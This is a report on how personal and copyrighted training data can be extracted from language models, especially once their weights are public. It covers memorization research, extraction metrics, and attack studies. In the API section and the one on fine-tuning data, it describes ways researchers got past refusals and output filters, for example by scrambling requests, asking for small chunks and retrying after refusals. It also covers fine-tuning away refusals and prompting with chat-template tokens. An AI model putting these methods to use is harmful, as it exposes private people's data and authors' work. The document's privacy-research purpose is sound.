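# What data leakage risk means when a model's weights are already public

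## Weights, training data and kinds of access

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers train it on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, that usually includes personal data such as names, addresses, court cases and biographies. Some of this data can be recovered from the finished model, a problem generally called data leakage. How much can leak depends partly on how the developer distributes the model.

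In this report, an API model is one that stays on its developer's servers and that people query through an API (application programming interface). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training text. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the best open-weight models trail the best API models by six months to a year.

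### What is in the file

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Together with its architecture, which fixes how they are combined, they are enough to run the model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of these two open-weight models has 116.8 billion weights in a 60.8 GiB file. The file would be several times bigger without quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, with some rounding. OpenAI stores most of the weights at 4.25 bits each, so the larger model fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory.

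Nothing in the file looks like text. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and the gpt-oss models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. During training, the software takes a passage and computes, at every position, a probability for each token in the vocabulary given the tokens before it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually comes next, so it is zero if that probability was 1 and large if it was tiny. The software then computes the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and moves on to the next batch of text. Training gpt-oss repeated this process over trillions of tokens.

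The finished model's raw output at each step is one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A standard formula turns them into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{\ell_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u/T}}$$

Here $\ell_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting. If the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, with logits 5, 4 and 1, then their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 72%, 27% and 1%. At a temperature of 0.5, Canberra's probability rises to 88%.

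In the next step, sampling, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. It may first discard all but the *k* most likely tokens. If *k* is 1, it always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) describes this pipeline as covering the methods commonly used by commercial APIs. Someone who receives only the sampled text therefore sees one token per step rather than the full list of 201,088 scores.

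Training usually has two stages. Pretraining on a very large dataset produces a base model. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on a much smaller, more selective dataset to turn it into a chatbot or a specialized model. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again.

### Why some passages stay in the weights

Most of what a model learns in training is general, such as grammar, the format of a business letter, and facts that appear on thousands of pages. Memorization is the storage of specific training text, and a model doesn't have room for much of it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight by training small models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about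 3.6 gigabytes, while one model of that size was trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly two thousand times as much. This is an extrapolation, because the models measured had 20 million weights or fewer. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) found only 0.5 to 1 bit per weight with a different set-up. At either rate, a model that size could not store most of its pretraining text word for word.

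Repetition is the best-established reason a model memorizes a given passage. Each time the passage recurs in training, the update moves the weights the same way. To test this, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained pairs of models, one on ordinary web text and the other on the same text plus biographies, book passages and other inserts, each repeated between 0 and 256 times. Memorization rose with the number of copies and fell as the corpus grew, so models memorize a password that appears once in a small corpus better than the same password in a large one. When a biography appeared 16 times among 100 billion tokens, an attacker who already had the rest of the biography could almost always pick the missing detail from a list of candidates. An attacker with only the person's name did much worse. Memorization of inserts that appeared only in the first quarter of training had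 faded by the end, while inserts confined to the last quarter were memorized better than those spread over the whole run.

"Rare" text can mean text made of unusual words or text that occurs only a few times. A model predicts an ordinary sentence mostly from general patterns. Those patterns don't help with text of the first kind, such as a serial number or a line in another alphabet, so the model can lower its loss on that text only by memorizing it. In a dataset without duplicates, Morris and colleagues found that the passages with the rarest words were typically the most memorized. Their small model had trained on mostly English text, yet seventeen of its twenty most memorized passages contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and it reproduced one Japanese sequence in full from a single token.

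*Memory Dial* (2026) reports that passages of frequent tokens are easier to memorize, which conflicts less with the result from Morris and colleagues than it seems to. *Memory Dial* uses the plain loss on the passage as its measure, and common words have a low loss in any competent model, memorized or not. Morris and colleagues subtract what a second, reference model can already predict. In the *Memory Dial* experiments, too, the rare passages improved most when the training method pushed harder towards memorization.

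Models seldom memorize passages that occur only once or a few times in the training data, according to the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), but they do memorize some. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied why this happens in Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the training data and many intermediate versions. They compared memorized passages that occur more than five times in the data with memorized passages that occur five times or fewer. Training on the rest of the data kept weakening the memorization of the frequent passages, which needed repeated exposure to stay memorized. The infrequent ones lay, on average, in directions in the weights that other updates hardly changed. This explanation rests on a small sample (32 passages per group) and leaves open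 why a particular passage ends up in such a direction. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, also say that some text ends up in the weights for reasons "not fully understood".

Model size also affects memorization. Wei and colleagues found that their model with 8 billion weights needed fewer copies of a text to memorize it than their model with 1 billion. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same trend with random sequences of ones and zeros. After training on other random sequences, their largest one-layer model memorized some new sequences from a single exposure. Eichin and colleagues partly disagree. They found that larger Pythia models forget less, but did not find that they memorize faster.

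### A ladder of access

What an attacker can get out of a model depends on what the attacker can see and change. The possibilities form a rough ladder.

At the lowest level of access, the attacker sends a prompt and gets back only text, with no probabilities. Liu and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude among the services that work this way. The attacker supplies the opening of a document, asks for the rest, and rewords the request if the model refuses. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 to continue the first Harry Potter book from its opening lines. They recovered 76.8% and 70.3% of the book, respectively, nearly word for word. A failed attempt, however, reveals very little, because the passage may be missing from the weights, or its correct next token may have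 been only the second most likely at one point.

If an API also returns a few token probabilities, an attacker can see when the model nearly produced the right text. Liu and colleagues report that APIs typically return at most the 20 most likely tokens, and that Microsoft's Azure service returns at most five. An attacker who suspects that a certain phone number was in the training data can send the text up to the third digit and read the probability of the fourth, even if the model would have printed something else. This takes one query per token and works only while the right token is among those returned.

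An attacker with the full weights can get every logit at every position in a passage from a single pass through the model. The attacker can then calculate the extraction probability, the chance that the model produces the exact continuation of a given opening, instead of estimating it from repeated tries. Cooper and colleagues used this to score entire books, starting a new test window every ten characters. They worked with 200 books and 14 models, and *The Great Gatsby* alone gave about 27,000 windows. The weights also let the attacker read the model's internal values, compute its gradients, and alter it, for instance by fine-tuning, with no operator watching.

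The next kind of access is to the weights plus an earlier checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights at one point in its history, and developers often publish both the base model and the fine-tuned one. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples. Subtracting one set of weights from the other leaves only the effect of the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data is a promising target because it may take up less than a gigabyte, which is small enough for a large model to memorize. The paper uses the difference in weights to select public web documents that would push the base model in the same direction as the unknown data. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the logits of the two models. After fine-tuning on texts about baking, for example, the token "cake"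 may score higher even in the middle of an unrelated page. *WARP* (2026) estimates the proportions of different subject areas in the fine-tuning data. All three methods show what the data was like or about, but they don't recover the documents themselves.

The fullest access is to both the weights and the published training data, as with Pythia and Hubble. An attacker can search the corpus for a name, count the copies, and prompt the model with the exact words that precede a sensitive detail. But anyone who has the corpus already has the personal data, so this kind of access is mostly useful to researchers, who can check an attack's results against the actual training data. It becomes a privacy problem when the publisher later deletes a document from the corpus, because the weights people have already downloaded don't change.

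A developer can publish the training data without the earlier checkpoint, or the checkpoint without the data, so the levels of access do not form a strict order. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot limit any user to a lower level of access. Someone who uses gpt-oss through a company's chat page sees only text, but can also download the weights. Any judgement about leakage from an open-weight model therefore has to assume that the attacker has the full weights.

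### What the developer gives up

Short of publishing the weights, a developer keeps some operational control over a model. Publication ends it, and the following go:

- Output filters. An API operator can run a second program that reads each answer and blocks, say, anything shaped like a credit card number. Developers can publish such safeguards alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls them trivial for users to disable.
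- Refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused to go on after the first chapter of Harry Potter, which left Ahmed and colleagues with 4% of the book. A trained refusal does travel with the weights. It just doesn't bind anyone: OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the gpt-oss models to bypass theirs.
- Rate limits. Even that one chapter took 5,179 scrambled versions of the opening request. An operator who allows a hundred requests a day turns this into seven weeks' work. On the attacker's own hardware there is no such cap.
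- Logs. Thousands of near-identical requests for the opening of one book stand out in an operator's records. When the model runs on a private machine, the developer has no records.
- Account bans. The operator who spots those requests can close the account behind them. The gpt-oss models come with a usage policy, but a downloader who breaks it has no account to lose.
- Silent patches. Earlier versions of ChatGPT gave out training text in response to simple repetitive strings. OpenAI can change ChatGPT on its own servers for every user at once, whereas a corrected set of open weights is a new file that people are free to ignore.
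- Withdrawal. By 29 November 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had yielded nearly all of the same book, was gone from Claude's own interface (Ahmed and colleagues give no reason for its removal). OpenAI has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. In the model card OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot revoke access once the weights are out.

An API doesn't fully prevent leakage either. Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their method in September 2025, and after 90 days it still worked on some of the systems. API controls sometimes fail, but a model with public weights has no such controls at all. Its developer still benefits from whatever it did before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), writing about misuse in general, describes careful curation and filtering of the training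 data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove afterwards. The same holds for personal data, since fine-tuning cannot bring back the text of a record that the developer removed before training.

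## What still counts as a leak after release

Since a developer cannot take back published weights, it is tempting to conclude that leakage stops being a question after release, because whatever the model could give away is already out. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Anyone may already have the file.
2. A leak is the disclosure of information to someone who lacked access to it.
3. So no further leak is possible.

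The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that anyone who has the file can access the information in it.

### Having the file and reading it

Almost anyone may already have the weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that even if hosting sites stop further downloads, users can keep sharing their copies. Most people never download a large model, and many lack the hardware or skill to run one, but the people to worry about, such as a stalker or a prying employer, may be among those who do.

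In the definition of a leak, "access" means access to information, such as a patient's diagnosis, whereas publishing a model's weights gives everyone access to a file of numbers. Suppose a hospital posts an encrypted archive of its patient records by mistake. Anyone can download the archive, but it is unreadable without the key. If someone works out the key two years later, thousands of diagnoses reach people who did not know them. It seems reasonable to call this a leak, even though the archive was already public.

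Extracting training data from public weights takes a method, and often some prior knowledge, such as the words that come just before a sensitive detail. Unlike an encrypted archive, weights have no key that opens them all at once, and most of the training text is not in them word for word. Morris and colleagues note in their work on approximating fine-tuning data that even with the weights of both DeepSeek-R1 and its base model public, there was much public speculation about what data had turned the base model into R1. Cooper and colleagues also distinguish, in law, between what weights contain and what people can extract, since a copy of a book inside the weights may matter to copyright even if nobody has a practical way to get it out.

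### Attacks that arrive after release

Methods for extracting training data from weights also improve. Brown, Lee and colleagues argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) that current results understate the risk because attack algorithms only get better. Someone who saved a copy of the weights in 2023 still has the same weights and can try every method published since.

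Meta released LLaMA 1 in early 2023 and restricted who could have it, but the restrictions proved hard to enforce. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues tested it with a measure of extraction probability that did not exist when the model came out, and found that one version would complete a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly about one time in three. In their main experiments they count a passage as extracted if the model would produce it exactly at least once in a thousand tries. They suggest that the law may need a different threshold, since the practical risk may be small if a single copy takes thousands of prompts. But they add in a footnote that their newer methods can often extract such borderline passages from the unchanged weights nearly word for word in one try.

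Private information can still leak after a model's weights are released. A patient whose diagnosis nobody has yet extracted from the weights still has something to lose, and how much the developer gave away on release day depends on methods that nobody had at the time. When assessing the developer's responsibility, it is reasonable to treat the release as the only leak, since publishing the weights was the developer's last real decision about them.

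### Five kinds of disclosure

People use "leak" for at least five kinds of information that someone can learn with a model's help. These leaks harm different people, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

The most obvious leak is when the model reproduces a passage from its training data verbatim. This harms the person the passage is about, or its author if the text was confidential. Brown and colleagues mention a programmer who had put their name, address and phone number on the code-sharing site GitHub as contact details. Researchers later extracted those details from a language model.

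When a chatbot gives out a person's phone number, the number has leaked from the weights only if the model memorized it, though the unwanted calls are the same whatever its source. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025), an entry in its record of AI incidents, describes how Meta's assistant gave a private person's number to a user who wanted to contact a train company. Gizmodo (2026), drawing on an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that a software developer in Israel began receiving customer service calls after Google's Gemini gave out his number. In either case, the model may have memorized the number, found it on the web while answering, or generated digits that happened to belong to someone.

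A model can also disclose a fact about a person without repeating any passage. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) defines such a fact as a link between a person, a property and a value (Alice, marital status, divorced) that the model has learned well enough for someone to recover it. A filter that looks for copied sentences will miss it because the wording can differ. The person harmed may have written none of the text. In an example from Brown and colleagues, Alice tells Bob about her divorce, and Bob tells Charlie and asks Alice who will have custody of the children. Deleting all of Alice's messages would leave two from Bob that reveal the divorce. Staufer adds that models may make up details about people when a prompt gives them little context. Such false details can damage a reputation, but they don't disclose a fact about the person.

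In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and learns only that it was in the training set, which can still be harmful. The US standards institute NIST (2025) gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where anyone in the data has the disease. The harm depends on how the records got into the dataset. If a model was trained on a general crawl of the web, an attacker who confirms that a public page was in the training set learns little more than that the page was online.

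Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, tested how well an attacker can estimate overall proportions in a secret training set, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have HIV. They fine-tuned three open-weight models on sets of 6,500 conversations between patients and doctors, in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women. The attacker prompts the model with an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", collects 2,000 continuations, and uses another model to label the patient's gender in each one. The attacker's estimate is the share of women among the continuations where the gender is clear.

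When Llama 3 was trained on whole conversations, estimates of the share of women among the patients were off by less than 1.5 percentage points on average. When it was trained only to produce the doctor's replies, they were off by about 6 to 24 points, probably because patients reveal their gender mostly in their own words. In that second case, an attacker who has similar conversations could do better by fine-tuning several dozen models on data with known shares of women and learning which word frequencies rise and fall with the share. This reduced the error to between 7 and 11 points.

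The harm from this kind of attack falls on the owner of the data, since no patient is identified. The owner might be a company whose rivals learn that most of its customers are poor, or a hospital that fears stigma. Protecting individual records does not solve the problem. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model, but NIST notes that several papers report negative results for it as a defence against these attacks. Huang and colleagues tried changing the temperature so that the model's output no longer mirrors its training data, but warn that this may fail against someone who has the weights and can choose the temperature. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) proposes alignment, further training that steers a model towards preferred behaviour. With public weights, an attacker could try to undo that by fine-tuning the model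 again.

The last kind is a guess about a person that uses no stored data about them. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for attributes such as age, income and location. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of what human labellers cost. From a remark about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, GPT-4 worked out that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. A check for memorization found only a few common web addresses and quotations. ("Attribute inference", a common name for such guessing, can mislead: NIST uses it for recovering the missing part of a training record, which does rely on stored data.)

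*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify people by name, rather than only infer their attributes. The researchers took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers, and had an agent with web search look for each person. It named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. The success rate would be lower for most pseudonymous accounts, because people who link to their profiles are easier to find than people who are hiding.

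Such guesses can harm anyone who writes under a pseudonym, even if nothing they wrote was in a training set. Filtering the training data would not protect them, so these guesses are not leakage from the weights in the sense of the other four. Releasing the weights still matters, because someone running an open-weight model can train away its refusals. When Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on interviews with 33 scientists, it refused or gave no answer in 22 cases.

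### Text that was already online

Brown and colleagues reject the related argument that, because most training text came from the public web, a model that repeats it discloses nothing new. They draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether it is acceptable to pass on information depends on five things: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Changing any of these may change what privacy people can expect. The programmer on GitHub gave out a phone number so that users of the code could get in touch. If a chatbot gives that number to a stranger, both the recipient and the terms have changed.

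If this is right, the original argument defines a leak too narrowly, because passing on information can violate someone's privacy even if the recipient could have found it elsewhere. Brown and colleagues add that text is often online without the consent of the person it concerns. Someone may have posted it to expose them, or it may come from leaked or subpoenaed emails. In the emails of the energy company Enron, for instance, an employee gives his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. People also edit and delete what they have posted, and a model trained on the earlier version then works as an archive of it. Similarly, the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) lists whether people know that their data is online among the factors that affect what they can reasonably expect.

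A search engine also takes the phone number out of its context, and does so more easily. It needs no 80 GB graphics processor or carefully chosen prompt, it finds text that appeared on a single page, and it links to that page so the searcher can check the digits. A model may well have failed to memorize the number, or may get a digit wrong. Contextual integrity can explain why the search engine and the model are both objectionable, but it doesn't measure how much worse the model makes things.

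The reply works less well once the page is gone. It also overlooks that an attacker can use the model and a search engine together. A search engine returns pages, but somebody still has to read them and connect the clues. Lermen and colleagues call the protection that this effort used to give "practical obscurity". They say the agents pick up the same signals as a skilled investigator would, but the cost has changed.

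### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what was already possible without it. Kapoor and colleagues allow different baselines, including web search and closed models, and break the assessment into six steps: name the threat, estimate the existing risk, look at existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily people could defend against it, and state the uncertainties. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) applies the idea to search and recommends existing web search as the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues designed the method for deliberate misuse, such as scams and cyberattacks. The seven kinds of misuse they survey do not include leaks of training data, but the steps do not exclude them.

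Information can still leak from a model after its weights are public. Suppose the right prompt can extract any of three items from one set of open weights: a celebrity's birthday, a private person's phone number from a page since deleted, and a clinical note that was never public. These cases differ, even though all three items are in a file that anyone can obtain.

A birthday that is already in encyclopedias adds no risk, because removing it from the weights would not make it harder to find.

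The marginal risk from the phone number changes over time. On release day the page is still up, and a search engine finds the number faster than the model does, so an assessment made that day would put the marginal risk near zero. Six months later the owner starts to get threatening calls, deletes the page and asks the search engines to drop it. The marginal risk is now higher, although the model is the same, because the weights are one of the few places where the number survives. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the general point that a baseline comparison at release does not settle how much harm a model could do later, though its examples are about misuse.

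How much the risk has risen depends on where else the number can still be found, such as in an archived copy of the page, a data broker's list, or perhaps another model. The method therefore has an awkward consequence when two open-weight models hold the number. Each adds little to what the other already exposes, so neither developer seems to have a reason to remove it.

If a hospital fine-tuned the model on its own clinical notes before publishing it, those notes have no public source, so whatever the model discloses about them is added risk. A single disclosed fact can harm a patient, even if the full note never comes out. Brown and colleagues cite an experiment on models trained on clinical notes in which more than 4% of the generated sentences that contained a patient's name also contained one of that patient's true conditions. If all the notes came from an HIV clinic, revealing that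 a patient's note was in the training data can also harm that patient.

If the baseline is the same model behind an API, the added risk looks smaller, because the API might have leaked the note too. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe. But suppose the best attack known today would produce the note once in ten million tries, and someone later publishes a better one. A hospital that kept the model behind an API could take it down, but it could not withdraw weights that were already public, so the patient's risk would no longer be that low.

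## Extracting text by prompting, with and without the weights

Someone who has both a model's weights and a clinical note can calculate almost immediately how likely the model is to produce that note, even if the odds are one in ten million. An API user who sees only text has to prompt the model repeatedly and count how often the note appears.

### The odds of an exact copy

The usual test for memorized text, discoverable extraction, uses a 100-token passage of known training text. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens (about 38 words) and lets it continue by greedy decoding. If the next 50 tokens match the original exactly, the passage counts as extracted. Developers who publish memorization rates for their models usually rely on this test.

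It gives only a yes or a no. The extraction probability gives the odds of an exact copy when the software samples at random:

$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} P(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

Here $z_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the passage, and $P$ is the probability of that token given all the tokens before it. If each of the 50 suffix tokens has a probability of 90%, the product is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, so someone who sends the same prefix repeatedly will get the exact suffix about once in 200 tries.

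Greedy decoding would produce that suffix every time, because a token with a probability of 90% is always the most likely one. Suppose instead that 49 of the tokens have a probability of 99%, and the remaining one has 40% while a wrong token in its place has 50%. Greedy decoding always picks the wrong token, so the passage never counts as extracted, although random sampling would produce it in about a quarter of tries.

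The suffix with a 0.5% probability has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 200 tries through an API, and reaching a 95% chance takes nearly 600 tries. A user who hasn't seen a suffix after 600 tries still can't tell whether its probability is one in a thousand or zero. With the weights, the tester can get every probability in the formula from a single pass over all 100 tokens, without sampling, because the suffix is already known.

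Liu and colleagues measure the risk by the number of queries an attack takes. An API meets their standard at level *b* if any attacker needs, on average, at least $2^b$ queries to obtain a protected string of a given length. Level 20 means about a million queries, which protects a model only if attackers must query it through an API.

The one-pass calculation suits an auditor, or an attacker who has a list of candidates to check. An attacker who doesn't know the suffix can use the weights to search for it. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial continuations at each step and drops the rest, so it can still find the suffix when the right token was only the second most likely at some step. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses a version of this search to calculate a lower bound on the probability that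 a model produces a nearly exact copy. The exact-match formula excludes such copies, even if only a comma differs.

### Two hundred books

Earlier studies mostly reported averages over random passages, but a copyright case is about a particular book, so Cooper and colleagues measured books one at a time. They took 200 from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. They drew half at random and chose the rest by hand, including popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who had sued Meta. They tested 14 models, including several generations of Llama as well as Pythia, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and Phi 4.

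The researchers started a new 100-token window every ten characters, so the windows overlap heavily. They did this because outsiders don't know where a developer cut the text for training, and a model may complete a passage from one starting point but not from another a few words later. A suffix needs an average probability of about 87% per token to reach their threshold of 0.1%. The researchers then calculated coverage, the share of a book's characters that fall inside at least one extracted suffix.

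To check whether a threshold of one in a thousand would count lucky guesses as memorization, the researchers ran the same test on books the models could not have memorized. They gave Llama models books published in 2025, after their training had ended, and gave Phi 4 copyrighted books that its developer had not trained it on. Almost nothing passed except copyright notices and famous quotations, which a model can learn from other sources. In one new novel with about 62,000 windows, no other suffix had even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being generated. The threshold therefore probably misses some memorized text, but it is unlikely to count text that a model never saw.

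Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. The main exceptions were the Llama 3 and 3.1 models with 70 billion weights. Llama 3.1 70B reached 49% coverage of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek and Qwen models of similar size reached 4% and 6%. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of the first Harry Potter book was about 96%, and 43% of the book was in suffixes that the model would produce at least half the time. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta, was below 0.4% for every model.

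Llama 3.1 70B had memorized practically all of Orwell's *1984*, even though its average extraction rate over random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%. Similarly, a model with a low average extraction rate for personal data could still have memorized a particular person's data.

The length of the prefix also matters. For Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of context to nearly 80% with 800 tokens. But large parts of other books in the training data stayed below the threshold at every length.

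A model that is likely to reproduce short passages may still fail to produce a whole book, because one mistake may make the text that follows diverge from the original. Cooper and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 70B and the first Harry Potter book. They gave the model the first few words, used beam search, and fed its own output back to it as context for the next piece. The model received no other text from the book except the chapter headings, which their program inserted. It generated nearly the entire book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1, and most of the differences were in formatting. Beam search isn't random, so the researchers can repeat the result. They describe it as an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

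### The same book through an API

Discoverable extraction rarely works on a commercial chatbot, which tends to reply to a passage rather than continue it, so Ahmed and colleagues asked the models outright to continue the text. They tried thirteen books on four commercial models in August and September 2025 and counted only nearly exact runs of at least 100 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, and the continuation requests cost about $120. Partial copies cost about $2 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and about $8 from Grok 3. One unbroken run from Gemini was 9,070 words.

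Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, but most of the experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published after all four models were trained, and none of them could continue it.

Gemini and Grok complied with the request straight away, while Claude and GPT-4.1 complied only with a scrambled version of it. Later in the process, Gemini sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, but the researchers got past this filter by adjusting the request and the settings. Claude stopped refusing once they asked for less text at a time. A filter that checks each answer separately can miss a book extracted in small pieces.

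Only GPT-4.1 regularly refused to continue after the first chapter, and even it sometimes complied with a request it had earlier refused. The researchers recovered more text by starting afresh at each chapter and retrying after refusals. The refusals had limited GPT-4.1's output, but its weights contained at least part of the later chapters.

Safeguards made extraction slower and, in some cases, much less complete. They also make memorization in an API model hard to measure. Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the four models by their results, since the settings differed and an attempt may have failed because of a refusal even if the model had memorized the text. OpenAI could calculate the probability of extracting any given passage from GPT-4.1, but outsiders can't. The experiments tested the services as they were in 2025, and the filters may have changed since.

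### Drawing out the fine-tuning data

Some extraction methods don't need a passage from the training data. Developers fine-tune chatbots on conversations in a fixed format, called the chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins. These tokens usually don't occur in pretraining. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that a model prompted with only the template's opening tokens tends to write a question and answer that closely resemble its fine-tuning data.

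They tested this on OLMo 2, an open-weight model with published training data. They generated a million texts from the version with 13 billion weights and looked for the closest match to each in the fine-tuning set. Hardly any of the outputs they checked were close enough to count as memorized when judged by edit distance, which counts the characters that differ. They then used an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. They found at least ten times as many matches this way, which they call a conservative estimate.

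In one example, the model reproduced an arithmetic problem and its worked solution but changed most of the multiple-choice options. The similarity between the two versions was 0.99 out of 1 by meaning but only 0.70 by edit distance, well below the usual cut-off of 0.9. The changed options hardly matter to someone who wants to copy a rival's training data. When the researchers trained a smaller OLMo model on about 930,000 extracted examples, it did about as well on most benchmarks as one trained on the original data, though it was clearly worse at following instructions.

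Matching by meaning suits some kinds of personal data better than others. It can detect a sentence that reveals Alice's divorce in new words. But it can also match two sentences that differ only in the digits of a phone number, even though the wrong digits don't disclose the number. A model can also write a question similar to one in its training data simply because it has learned that type of question.

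Exact copies are firmer evidence. The researchers found that Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced, word for word, some of the maths questions it was trained on. This was surprising because the model had learned from them by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and doesn't directly train a model to predict the wording of the questions.

This method depends on having the weights, because whoever runs a model decides which tokens it receives. An API operator normally adds the template tokens around the user's text. Barbero and colleagues think users might be able to imitate these tokens in a closed model, but they did not test this.

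### Does the attacker already have the text?

One objection to discoverable extraction is that an attacker who can supply the exact 50 tokens before a passage must have a copy of the document, which probably includes the passage, and so hardly needs to extract it. Cooper and colleagues largely accept this objection as it applies to piracy. Copying a book with their window method would require at least half of the book as prefixes and possibly a thousand tries per suffix, with no sign of which output was correct.

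The test still measures memorization despite this objection, since a model that completes a long passage exactly must have stored it in some form. But the objection limits what we can conclude about real attacks from the results. For books, the Harry Potter experiment partly answers it, because a few words were enough there. For personal data, the valuable part may be a single line, and someone else may already have the text around it. They might have the visible part of a redacted letter, or a copy of a web page saved after the owner removed a phone number.

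An attacker who remembers only roughly what a document said is much worse off than one who has its exact words. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, tested seven open-weight models on web text that contained email addresses, phone numbers or Twitter handles. They gave each model the 200 tokens before the item, in the original English, in faithful translation and in paraphrase. With a French translation, Llama 3.2 3B still produced 59% as many correct email addresses as with the English original. Paraphrasing reduced recovery more. Even in English, it cut the number of recovered email addresses and handles to between a quarter and a third on average.

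*Private Memorization Editing* (2025) similarly contrasts an attacker who has some of the training text with one who knows only a person's name, and notes that the first can extract more.

The best reply to the objection comes from attacks that use no training text. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) studied seven older open-weight models whose training data included the Enron emails. Given prompts with the layout of an email but none of its content, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, produced 374 different email addresses from the Enron data in 5,000 attempts. Prompting with the opening words of real Enron emails raised that count only slightly, to 413, but raised the count of phone numbers from 76 to 180.

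Such an attacker still has to separate the real details from the invented ones. GPT-J generated nearly 5,000 different email addresses in response to the empty layouts, and only 7.5% of them were in the Enron data. Makhlouf and colleagues could identify those because they had the training set. A spammer could email every address and lose little, but someone looking for one person's private number can't do much with a list of mostly invented numbers. The attacker also can't choose whose details come out. The objection is therefore stronger against a targeted attack than against an indiscriminate one.

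### From books to contact details

An email address or phone number is easier to extract than a 50-token suffix because it is much shorter. If each token has a probability of 90%, the joint probability is 59% for five tokens and 0.5% for fifty. But a short string is also easier to guess. The controls that Cooper and colleagues ran show that a model doesn't produce 50 tokens of an unseen novel by luck, though they don't show this for an address made up of a first name, a surname and "gmail.com". Small errors also matter more in short strings, since a phone number with one wrong digit may belong to a stranger, while a nearly exact copy of a chapter is still a copy.

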